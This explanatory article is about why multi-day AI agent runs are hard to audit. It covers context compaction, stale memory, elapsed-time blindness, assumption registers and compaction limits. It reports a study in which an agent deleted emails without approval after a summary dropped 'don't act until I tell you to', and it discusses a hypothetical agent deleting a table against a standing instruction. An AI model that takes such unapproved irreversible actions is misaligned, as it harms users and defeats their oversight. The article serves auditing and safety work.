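# Temporal opacity in long-running AI agents: why multi-day plans are hard to trace and audit, and how to make them reviewable

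## What a multi-day agent run leaves behind

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) and carries out the actions the model specifies, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. In 2026, some agents work on a single task for days. The longer an agent runs, the harder it is to tell what assumptions it was working from at a given moment, why it acted as it did and whether it had permission. *Temporal opacity* describes this difficulty. The term has no settled definition, and engineers who deal with the problem tend to write about auditing, monitoring or observability instead.

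### The agent loop

A language model generates text using only what it learned in training and the text of the current call. The *harness*, the ordinary code around the model, therefore has to assemble that input anew for every call. It also runs the model's tools, shortens its history and stores its memory.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cycle with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file. The harness sends the model that request, a fixed block of operating rules and a description of each available tool. The model responds that it will read the file and requests a shell command. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the input for the next call. In that call, the model locates the fault on line 42 and requests a patch. In the following call, it requests a run of the test suite.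 The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool.

In their example it doesn't get that far, because the test output is too long. Every model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can process in one call, and its reasoning often gets worse well before the input reaches that limit. So when the input passes some threshold below the limit, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing older parts of the working context with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. A summary can leave out things that matter later, including the user's original goal.

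The full history normally survives in storage, but the model stops receiving all of it. A harness could summarise the complete record anew for every query, and Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost and time this would take. For a history of 800,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a summary of 100,000, each query would cost $13 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, and writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents instead carry the old summary forward, and the next compaction summarises a text that already contains it. The text the model receives therefore differs more and more from the stored transcript as a run goes on. On Thursday, the transcript can still contain an instruction from Monday, word for word, that the model no longer receives.

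Real harnesses are messier than this sketch. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used the plain loop as their main control structure. Eleven combined several kinds of loop, and together the 13 agents used seven different strategies for shortening the context. These counts are a poor guide to what people use now, because the newest agent dates from March 2025 and the sample leaves out closed products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But Tirmazi and colleagues find the same core loop in most of the popular agents of 2026.

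A *run* is everything an agent does on one task from start to finish. A *session* is a continuous stretch of a run that shares one working context. When a session ends, its working context is lost, and the next session starts from whatever the agent or the harness wrote down. *Persistent memory* consists of notes the agent stores outside the context and can load again later. The harness can also store information. For example, Codex has a command for setting a goal, which the harness holds outside the context so that work continues through several compactions, as Journal du Net's *Agents de code* reported from an OpenAI event in Paris. An agent may also hand part of the task to a *sub-agent*, a second agent with its own working context, which starts with only the information the first agent passes along.

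All of this amounts to moving information between a handful of places. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count four: the working context, the session history (the full transcript, outside the prompt), persistent memory, and the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on. A *state transfer* is any movement of information between them, and Shah and Kathrotia distinguish eight kinds:

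- observation, which brings a file, a web page or a tool's output into the context
- context assembly, which loads rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories
- compaction
- memory writes
- consolidation, which merges older notes in persistent memory
- action, which changes the environment
- rollback, which returns the run to an earlier state
- delegation to a sub-agent

The *trace* is the stored record of a run's model calls, tool calls and results. Reviewers usually turn to it first, but it tends to contain less than they need. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker and found that the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without these records, a reviewer cannot even establish that an approval came before the action it was supposed to cover.

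### How long agents run

"How long can agents work?" can refer to how long the task would take a person or how much clock time the agent spends on it, and the two are easy to mix up.

The best-known figures measure tasks in human working time. They come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A shortage of long tasks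 probably explains much of this uncertainty. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

METR states that its time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's figures on its own research work also use human hours, so they don't show how long its agents ran. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reported that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 35% of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

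Most agent work is short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures cover only interactive use of one product, and they are old for this field.

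OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks" and concludes that monitoring actions one at a time is no longer enough. A timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* covers a run of about eleven days in August 2026, during which Claude produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, this had been expected to take years, so the run took roughly a hundredth of the expected time. Long runs also happen outside AI companies. At Monks, the agency arm of S4 Capital, some coding runs last 36 to 48 hours and larger projects take several days, according to its AI chief in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*.

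Other runs are long mainly because the agent waits. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works in short bursts between these waits. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Long-running agents*, similarly describes an agent that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". On Cloudflare's platform, anything the agent wrote to storage survives dormancy, but variables in memory and unfinished requests do not.

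The distinction between activity and elapsed time matters to a reviewer because they cause different problems. Model calls fill the context and force compactions, so an agent that makes a thousand calls in an afternoon may have its context summarized several times while the world around it barely changes. If an agent is idle for two weeks, its context doesn't fill, but a supplier may have raised its price before the agent resumes. A busy run of several days has both problems.

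Some runs may soon have no obvious end, so auditors could no longer count on reviewing them afterward. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex keeps working until someone puts it "to sleep", creating follow-up tasks for itself across sessions.

### Three questions about any action

An auditor who picks one action out of a long run wants to know three things about it:

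1. What did the agent believe at that moment?
2. Why did it choose this action?
3. Was it allowed to?

"Believe" is shorthand for what the text in the model's input at that call stated or implied to be true. Temporal opacity means that these questions become harder to answer as the run gets longer. Shah and Kathrotia similarly list what an operator must establish afterwards, namely why the agent took an action, which input caused it, and whether a recovery restored a safe state.

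It's worth checking an agent's permission, beliefs and reasons separately, because one can be sound when another isn't. An agent may act with valid permission on a belief that stopped being true two days earlier, or act without permission even though it has every fact right. In a short run, a reviewer can usually check all three by reading a single input from top to bottom. In a long run, the permission may be in a message from the first day, the belief in a note from an earlier session, and the reason in text that a later compaction removed.

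Temporal opacity is a different problem from the familiar one that neural networks are black boxes, which philosophers call "epistemic opacity" or "Humphreys opacity". The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) characterises the familiar problem as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known output in time for the person responsible. A language model is opaque in that way from its first call, and running for a week doesn't make any single call more so. If researchers could explain the model's internal computation perfectly, an auditor would know what the model did with its input on call 3,000, but not how a false sentence got into that input or whether anyone had approved the action. Conversely, good records can show whether an action was permitted even if the model's computation can't be explained. The question of why the agent acted involves both problems. Records can show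 which reasons the model wrote down, but whether those reasons produced the action depends partly on the computation inside.

Temporal opacity is different from two concepts with similar names. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses "temporal interpretability" for the study of how a model's internal representations change over the steps of a task, for instance to find where they began to diverge before a failure. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes agents that decide when to use a tool without properly accounting for elapsed time. This blindness is a defect in the agent that could well lead it to act on old information, whereas temporal opacity makes the agent hard for a person to review.

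### A running example

In an invented example, a firm tells an agent on Monday to move its customer records to a new database by Friday, and to delete nothing in the old one until the data manager confirms. The deletion rule is a *standing instruction*, one that must hold for the rest of the run. The agent notes 20 assumptions, including that the firm backs up the old tables every night.

The run takes 4,000 model calls, which is plausible given that Osmani's *Long-running Agents* puts the calls in a run of hours or days in the thousands. It also involves 8,000 state transfers, roughly one action out and one result back for each call. The agent's context is compacted 6 times and, if the compactions are evenly spaced, the agent makes about 570 calls between summaries.

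On Tuesday another team changes the backup from nightly to weekly. The agent's recorded assumption that backups run nightly was true when it was written and is now false. Restoring a table from backup can now lose seven days of changes instead of at most about one. On Thursday at 14:10 the agent deletes an old table, and a week later an auditor asks why.

By then the agent has finished, and the text the model worked from at 14:10 exists only if the harness saved it. The auditor can read the trace, but at one minute per model call that would take about 67 hours. If she goes straight to the deletion, she may find only a tool call, a table name and a result reporting success. Several explanations would fit that entry equally well. The data manager may have confirmed the deletion in a message that the trace doesn't include, or the agent may have misread some other message as the confirmation.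 One of the six summaries may have dropped the standing instruction, or the model may have seen the instruction and acted against it because it thought the nightly backup made the deletion harmless. If the data manager confirmed, the firm has a gap in its logging and possibly no violation. Otherwise the agent or the harness is faulty, and the firm needs to know which, because fixing a lossy summary won't stop a model from disregarding an instruction it can read.

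## Finding assumptions that have gone out of date

When the agent in the running example deletes the old table on Thursday, its note about nightly backups is two days out of date, even though no component has malfunctioned.

### How an assumption goes stale

On Monday the agent reads the backup schedule once and saves the note "Backups of the old tables run nightly," without a date or the name of the file it came from. On Thursday, when the agent is about to delete a table, the harness searches persistent memory for notes that resemble the current step. The search matches notes by topic, so it returns the backup note even though it is no longer true. The note enters the model's input in the present tense, next to things the agent learned a minute ago, and its wording doesn't show that it is older.

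The harness could have rejected the note as too old if it had been dated, and the agent could have reopened the schedule if the note had named its source. Notes that start with both can still lose them when the harness merges several notes into one.

Even when new evidence reaches the agent, the agent has to connect it to the old note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) studies the hard case, where a new observation makes an old belief untenable but nobody says so. In a *direct conflict* ("co-referential" in the paper), both observations concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated conflict*, a change in one fact undermines another that nobody mentions. For example, a user who cycles to work every day asks how to recover from a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning for a bike commute.

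A single message can contradict one of an agent's notes directly and undermine another indirectly. Suppose an agent has noted that backups run nightly and that a mistaken deletion would lose at most a day of changes. If a colleague writes that the backup job now runs on Sundays, the message directly contradicts the first note. It also undermines the second, but a reader will notice this only by working out that a table restored from a weekly backup could be missing up to a week of changes.

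### How often models notice

Chao and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 such conflicts from everyday life. Language models wrote each pair of old and new statements, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers then placed the pair in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total. Each conflict comes with three probes, which makes 1,200 queries. For the cyclist with the broken leg, they would look like this:

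- *State resolution* asks outright whether the user still commutes by bike.
- *Premise resistance* asks for a bike maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day". A correct answer rejects the premise.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* asks for a commute plan for this week. A correct answer takes the injury into account without any prompting.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the seven most relevant systems. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the other five are language models that received the conversation history directly.

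| Conflict and probe | Gemini-3.1-pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o-mini | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: asked outright | 92.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Direct: false premise | 30.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct: plain request | 71.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: asked outright | 69.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
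| Propagated: false premise | 14.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated: plain request | 55.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

The other eight systems scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. They were the models GPT-5.4-nano, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M2.5, and the memory systems Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and mem-0.

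The best existing model, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 55.2%. It recognised 92% of direct conflicts when asked outright, but when a question assumed the old fact was still true, it answered as if it were 70% of the time. It did worse on propagated conflicts in every probe.

The newest models in the test came out in February and March 2026, and both Google and OpenAI have released newer ones since. The test included no Anthropic model. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the open model Qwen3.5-27B, but Chao and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following and skill at searching long inputs also affect the scores. Each scenario contains a single change to one person's circumstances, whereas a data migration might involve dozens of changes that interact.

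The diagnosis of LightMem is probably the most useful result for anyone building an agent. When the researchers asked outright about the old fact, LightMem's search returned the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. But the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 56.1% of the cases where the new evidence was available. Much of the trouble began earlier, when the new evidence arrived. LightMem looked up the three most similar older entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Memory then held both the old and new facts, so a better search wouldn't have shown which one was current.

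CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, makes that decision when new evidence comes in. A model checks the older entries that the evidence might affect, including those on other topics, and labels each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. Later answers can rely only on entries that are still valid. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gains were large on false premises and direct questions but smaller on plain requests, where CUPMEM remained well below Gemini-3.1-pro, which had no memory system. That weakness matters in long runs because agents mostly face plain requests. For example, an agent working on a database moves on to the next table without anyone asking it whether backups still run nightly. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of facts a person's life contains, so using it for databases would require a new list.

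### Revoking a memory and what depends on it

Keeping outdated notes can be worse than keeping no notes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a stream of tasks in which the right tool for a job changes without warning. A memory that only adds entries helped while the old tool still worked. After a complete reversal, the success rate was 21.0% with that memory, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with TEPA, their system for revoking memories.

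They also give a condition for when the memory does more harm than good. If an outdated entry reaches the model with probability ξ and the model follows it with probability η, the entry lowers accuracy by at least ξη compared with a memory without it. The memory does net harm when ξη > b, where b is the accuracy gained from entries that are still correct.

TEPA files each entry under a key that identifies what it is about, such as "backup schedule, old tables". It counts the evidence with the same key that supports the entry and the evidence that contradicts it. When the contradictions outweigh the support by enough, TEPA moves the entry to an archive that ordinary searches don't reach. A memory that simply overwrote old values didn't work in this simulation. It stored only successful experiences, so the old tool stayed in memory until the agent happened to find a new one that worked.

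The 95% doesn't reliably predict what a real agent would gain, because programs with fixed rules made the choices in this simulation and each observation came with a clean key. On a separate test with a live model, TEPA answered 89.0% of questions about single facts, the same as a memory that overwrote old values, while the memory that only added entries answered 58.3%. When a question required chaining several facts, TEPA's accuracy was 4.0%. TEPA also needs more than one contradiction before it revokes an entry, so most of its errors came in the first few tasks after a reversal. That delay is tolerable when a failed attempt does little harm, but not when a single error, such as deleting the wrong table, can't be undone.

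Revoking the note about nightly backups leaves in place the conclusions the agent drew from it. *PACMI*, a system by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), stores links between memories to address this. When new evidence replaces a memory, PACMI follows the links and changes the status of everything that depends on it. In the migration, PACMI would mark the note about nightly backups "superseded" and the estimate that a mistaken deletion would lose at most a day of changes "needs verification". It would mark the decision to delete tables without first making a separate copy "historical only", so that the decision no longer guides current work. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s that recorded the justification for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when its justification failed.

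PACMI never deletes the old text, so an auditor can see what the agent believed before the correction. Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which a model rewrote outdated memories in place. That system answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

On Wang and colleagues' test of 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing system made 29. The links contributed little to this advantage. PACMI made 11 errors with link-following switched off, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0574), and 50 without its check for outdated premises in the question. Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence even without following links. The researchers also supplied the links by hand. In a real run, the agent or the harness would have to record them, and if one were missing, PACMI would keep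 a conclusion after its basis no longer held.

### Why agents misjudge elapsed time

CUPMEM, TEPA and PACMI all depend on new evidence. In the running example none arrives, because the other team changes the schedule on Tuesday and doesn't tell the agent. To discover the change, the agent has to recheck the schedule without any evidence that it has changed, and the most obvious reason to do so is that three days have passed.

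A language model has no clock, so it can't tell a two-second pause from a two-week one unless the harness records the time in its input. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tested whether recording the time is enough. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios, ranging from stock prices, which change within seconds, to archival records, which hardly change. From these they produced 1,864 conversations that end with a question the agent could answer either from an earlier result or by calling a tool again. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judgements were clear.

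They then scored 18 models on agreement with those judgements, giving equal weight to cases where people wanted a new tool call and cases where they didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them.

When given timestamps, most models called tools more often, even where people thought the old answer would do. They also made more calls as conversations got longer, possibly because they used the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed. That estimate is wrong when an agent sits idle, because time passes without new messages. The models could in principle reason about time, but they rarely did in this test. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

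Adding a reminder to the prompt ("Be aware of the time elapsed") did almost nothing. Worked examples of when to check again helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but few others. Training on part of the dataset greatly improved the small models the researchers tried it on. All of these models are now old, and the researchers scored them against human preference, not against whether the fact had actually changed.

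*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that models can be trained to use elapsed time. The researchers gave a small model multiple-choice decisions that depend on elapsed time, such as whether a stored result has expired or a background job has finished. After light training with the time written in the prompt, the model chose correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 55.1% in a control without the time. Feeding the time directly into the model's internal computation gave 93.1% accuracy, which fell to 33.2% when the researchers supplied the wrong times, so the clock has to be accurate.

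Even so, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks, which seems right for long runs as well. The harness can easily subtract one timestamp from another, so there is little reason to leave the check to a model that may overlook it.

### Errors that breed errors

A wrong belief can keep causing problems after the first mistake because the agent's own output stays in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context already contains its earlier ones.

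The task requires no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with an assigned number. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

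Even if a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to half after about 69 steps. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

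Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since reasoning models are now common in agents, self-conditioning may be less of a problem than the main result implies. That's uncertain because the reasoning models in this test didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be what protected them, and an agent in the middle of a migration has to build on its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated, without a controlled comparison, that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

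The experiment used wrong sums rather than outdated facts, so we can only infer that its result applies to stale assumptions. If it does, the harness should correct not only the note about backups but also correct or remove the plans and summaries that the agent wrote while it was treating the note as true. In the adding task, dropping older turns from the context improved accuracy, but that only works when later steps don't need those turns. Asking models to verify their own earlier answers had mixed results.

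### Keeping an assumption register

An *assumption register* is a table of the facts that a plan relies on and that could change. It is stored outside the model's context and has six fields, filled in here for the backup schedule.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Backups of the old tables run every night |
| Source | Configuration file of the backup scheduler |
| Time observed | Monday 09:40 |
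| Expected lifetime | One week |
| Decisions that depend on it | Delete old tables without first making a separate copy |
| Last check | Monday 09:40 |

The agent and the harness use it as follows:

1. When the agent makes a decision that relies on a changeable fact, it adds an entry or links the decision to an existing one. If the agent already keeps decision records, it can copy the links from there.
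2. The harness regularly compares the time since each entry's last check with its expected lifetime. When an entry expires, the harness reads the source again and records the result.
3. If a check fails or new evidence contradicts a claim, the harness marks the claim as false but keeps the entry. It also flags every decision in the dependency field for review.
4. Before any action that the agent can't undo, the harness re-checks every assumption the action depends on, whatever its age. If a check fails or the source is unavailable, the action waits.

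In this case the fourth step catches the error and the second doesn't. The agent guessed that the schedule would stay the same for a week, so on Thursday the entry hasn't expired. Some expected lifetimes will be too long, so an irreversible action needs a fresh check even if the entry hasn't expired. The check has to read the scheduler's configuration file, since the agent's notes would only confirm the old claim. It should also come immediately before the action. If the harness checks on Thursday morning and the agent deletes the table in the afternoon, someone may have changed the schedule in between.

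The data manager's approval to delete the table also belongs in the register, with its source and time, because the manager can withdraw it.

Each of the studies above supports part of this register, but none tested a complete register like it. The register's biggest weakness is that it contains only the assumptions somebody noticed. An agent may assume that nobody else is writing to the old database without recording that assumption, so no rule will trigger a check. A human reviewer could reduce this risk by reading the register at the start of the run and asking what is missing.

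### How quickly a plan goes stale

The running example has 20 assumptions. Suppose that each has a 2% chance per day of becoming false, that they change independently, and that a false one stays false. The chance that all 20 are still true after d days is 0.98^(20d), so the chance that at least one is stale is

1 − 0.98^(20d).

After three days this is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. After five days it's 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

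Assumptions are often not independent, because one event can change several facts at once. For example, moving the backup system to a new server could change the schedule, the storage location and the account that has access. The next table keeps the 2% daily chance but varies how the assumptions are grouped. All the assumptions in a group become false at the same time.

| Days | 20 independent | Five groups of four | All 20 together | Average number stale |
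|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10% | 2% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 6% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 87% | 40% | 10% | 1.9 |

The same number of assumptions go stale on average whether they are independent or linked. Independent assumptions mostly fail one or two at a time, but linked ones fail together, so their failures are less frequent and invalidate much of the plan. Fewer than 87% of five-day plans may therefore contain a stale assumption, but the damage may be worse in those that do. When one check fails, the harness should immediately check the other entries that have the same source or owner, since they may have failed too.

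The constant 2% is also a simplification, because some facts change faster than others. A database's name may stay the same for years, while the number of rows in an active table changes every minute. Changes also cluster around working hours and software releases, and the agent causes some of them, since each table it moves makes its earlier observations of the old database less accurate. The 2% is invented for the example, but a firm could estimate its own rates from the register. If checks on one kind of claim found 3 changes in 100 days of tracking, the daily rate would be roughly 3%.

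### When a check is worth its cost

Checking all 20 assumptions before each of the 4,000 model calls would take 80,000 checks. Most would be pointless, because most calls read a file or do something the agent can easily reverse. If the run includes 30 deletions and each depends on three assumptions, checking only those three before each deletion would take 90 checks.

The risk for a single deletion is also lower than that of the whole plan. With three independent assumptions, the chance that at least one is stale on Thursday is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. The chance that the backup schedule assumption is stale is about 6%.

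A simple rule is to check an assumption when p × L > c, where p is the chance that it is now false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c is the cost of the check. If p is 6%, a $1 check pays for itself when the possible loss is more than about $17. Reading a configuration file costs much less than $1, and losing a week of changes to customer records would cost far more than $17. If the only way to check is to interrupt the data manager, and an interruption costs the firm $50, the loss has to exceed about $850. The rule assumes that the check reliably detects a false assumption. If it detects only half of them, the loss has to be twice as large.

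Overhead grows faster when checks rely on a model. PACMI made 400 auxiliary model calls in its test and the best competing system made 100, so PACMI used 300 extra calls to avoid 26 errors, about 12 per error. That is a small overhead for preventing a lost table but a large one for preventing a slightly outdated restaurant recommendation.

When checking an assumption would be slow or unreliable, it may be easier to limit the loss if the assumption is wrong. The agent could make a fresh copy of the old table on Thursday before deleting it, so that the deletion wouldn't depend on the backup schedule.

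## Keeping instructions and decisions when the context is summarised

On Thursday the model receives the note about nightly backups, which is false. The harness may also have dropped the deletion rule, "Delete nothing until the data manager confirms", when it summarised Monday's conversation on Tuesday. In that case, the model no longer receives the rule on Thursday, even though it still applies.

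### How a coding agent compacts its context

Tirmazi and colleagues describe the procedure in Codex, and most popular coding agents do something similar:

1. Compaction starts when the conversation passes the model's token threshold, while the whole conversation still fits in one call.
2. The harness sends the model the conversation and a fixed prompt that tells it to write a summary. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, describe the usual product as a handoff summary covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps.
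3. The summary takes the place of the conversation, and the next compaction starts from it.

Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

Accounts differ on whether Codex keeps the user's earlier instructions when it summarises the history. Tirmazi and colleagues describe the summary as replacing the history, so Monday's deletion rule would survive only if the summary mentioned it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which used Codex's method as a comparison, describes it as keeping the user's earlier instructions alongside the summary, so the rule would survive word for word. Anyone planning a long run should check what their version does.

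Compaction can also happen at an awkward moment, in the middle of a job. Rombaut found that Codex has one mode for this, used when tool results push the input over the limit, and another for compacting before a user's message. An agent that gets one request on Monday and works alone until Friday will only compact mid-job.

Among the other agents in Rombaut's sample, OpenCode first replaces old tool outputs with short markers and summarises only if that doesn't free enough space. Gemini CLI follows each summary with an extra model call to check whether the summary lost anything critical. Aider overwrites its list of earlier messages with the summary, while OpenHands inserts a marker and leaves every original event in place. An auditor can therefore reconstruct far more from OpenHands than from Aider, although the model's input may be equally short in both.

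Summaries have to include this much because rereading the history is so expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that one fresh summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13. Reading accounts for $8 of this and writing for $5. Reusing stored computation for text the model has already processed can lower the reading cost, but it doesn't change the writing cost or the 26 minutes that writing takes. At those rates, a fresh summary before each of the migration agent's 4,000 calls would cost $52,000 and take 72 days.

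### Why the summary can't anticipate the auditor

Developers can request the important information in a compaction prompt, but what is important depends on questions that nobody has asked yet. Tirmazi and colleagues formalise this as a theorem by connecting compaction to an older problem in computer science.

In that problem, Alice has some data and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his question, and Bob has to answer from that message alone. The *one-way communication complexity* of a set of questions is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer them within a chosen error rate.

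Compaction has the same structure. The call that writes the summary is in Alice's position, with the conversation as its data. The later call that reads the summary is in Bob's. Any method of compaction consists of a rule for turning a conversation into a summary and a rule for turning a summary and a question into an answer. Any one-way protocol consists of exactly the same two rules. So every compaction method is also a protocol, with a message of the same length and the same errors, and every protocol is also a compaction method. If a shorter summary were possible, a shorter message would be too. The smallest sufficient summary therefore has the same length as the shortest sufficient message. (Methods that involve chance work the same way, provided that both sides share the same random numbers.)

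The proof is short, and its main use is to let people who build agents apply decades of results about Alice and Bob. For example, suppose the migration involves ten old tables and the data manager approves some of them for deletion. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of approvals. If the summary could take only 1,000 different forms, at least two of those sets would produce the same summary despite differing on at least one table. If the auditor asks whether the manager approved that table, the model gets the same input in both cases, so its answer will be wrong in one of them. Chai and colleagues make the same argument about agent histories in general.

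Answering correctly every time takes at least ten bits here, one per table, and any summary has room for that. A summary runs out of space when the questions could be about anything. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the outside packages a software project uses. A user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to identify every package the project uses, which takes about as much space as storing the names uncompressed.

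The auditor of a long run is in Bob's position. She arrives a week after the deletion and may ask about any table, file, message or reason. A summary written to help the agent finish the migration can serve that purpose perfectly and still contain nothing she needs. The only way around the limit is not to depend on the summary, so the harness has to keep the full history and, ideally, store each summary next to the text it replaced.

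The theorem is about how much information a summary must contain. It doesn't show that a language model could write the ideal summary or interpret it afterwards. It also assumes that nobody reads the summary before choosing the question, so it doesn't cover an auditor who reads the summary and then probes its gaps, though this can only make the task harder. The theorem covers a single compaction, and how errors grow over several is an open problem.

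### A deployed summariser against a Bloom filter

Tirmazi and colleagues measured how far Anthropic's compaction service, running on Claude Opus 4.8, is from the theoretical minimum. They used questions of the form "was this item on the list?", for which a *Bloom filter* is nearly optimal. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set. It never misses an item that is there, but it sometimes reports one that isn't.

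The researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the conversation. In the compaction prompt, they told the model that it would later have to identify whether particular addresses had been on the list, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. After compaction, they asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list. They repeated the test three times.

The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, so it did no better than guessing. Its summaries were about 14,000 bits long, slightly less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size would get about a third of the answers wrong. With the full list in its context, the model got only 2% wrong, so the loss came from compaction. The summaries gave a general description of the list (fake PayPal pages, Canadian hockey sites) and included a note that they couldn't record its contents.

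The test covers one service, one model, one prompt and one type of question, and Tirmazi and colleagues note that others may do better. The task is also poorly suited to a prose summary. But agents accumulate lists that matter to an audit, such as the tables they have moved, the files they have opened and the approvals they have received. A harness can easily write those lists to a file, and this result is a good reason to do so.

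### What happens to standing instructions

Summaries can lose a one-sentence standing instruction as well as 15,000 web addresses. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and the agent resumed from the summary. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

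The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of these sessions, the summary omitted the instruction and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then carried out that task, which the user had never set.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times, with a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." Five summaries kept the instruction. A deletion occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions continued from those summaries, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing.

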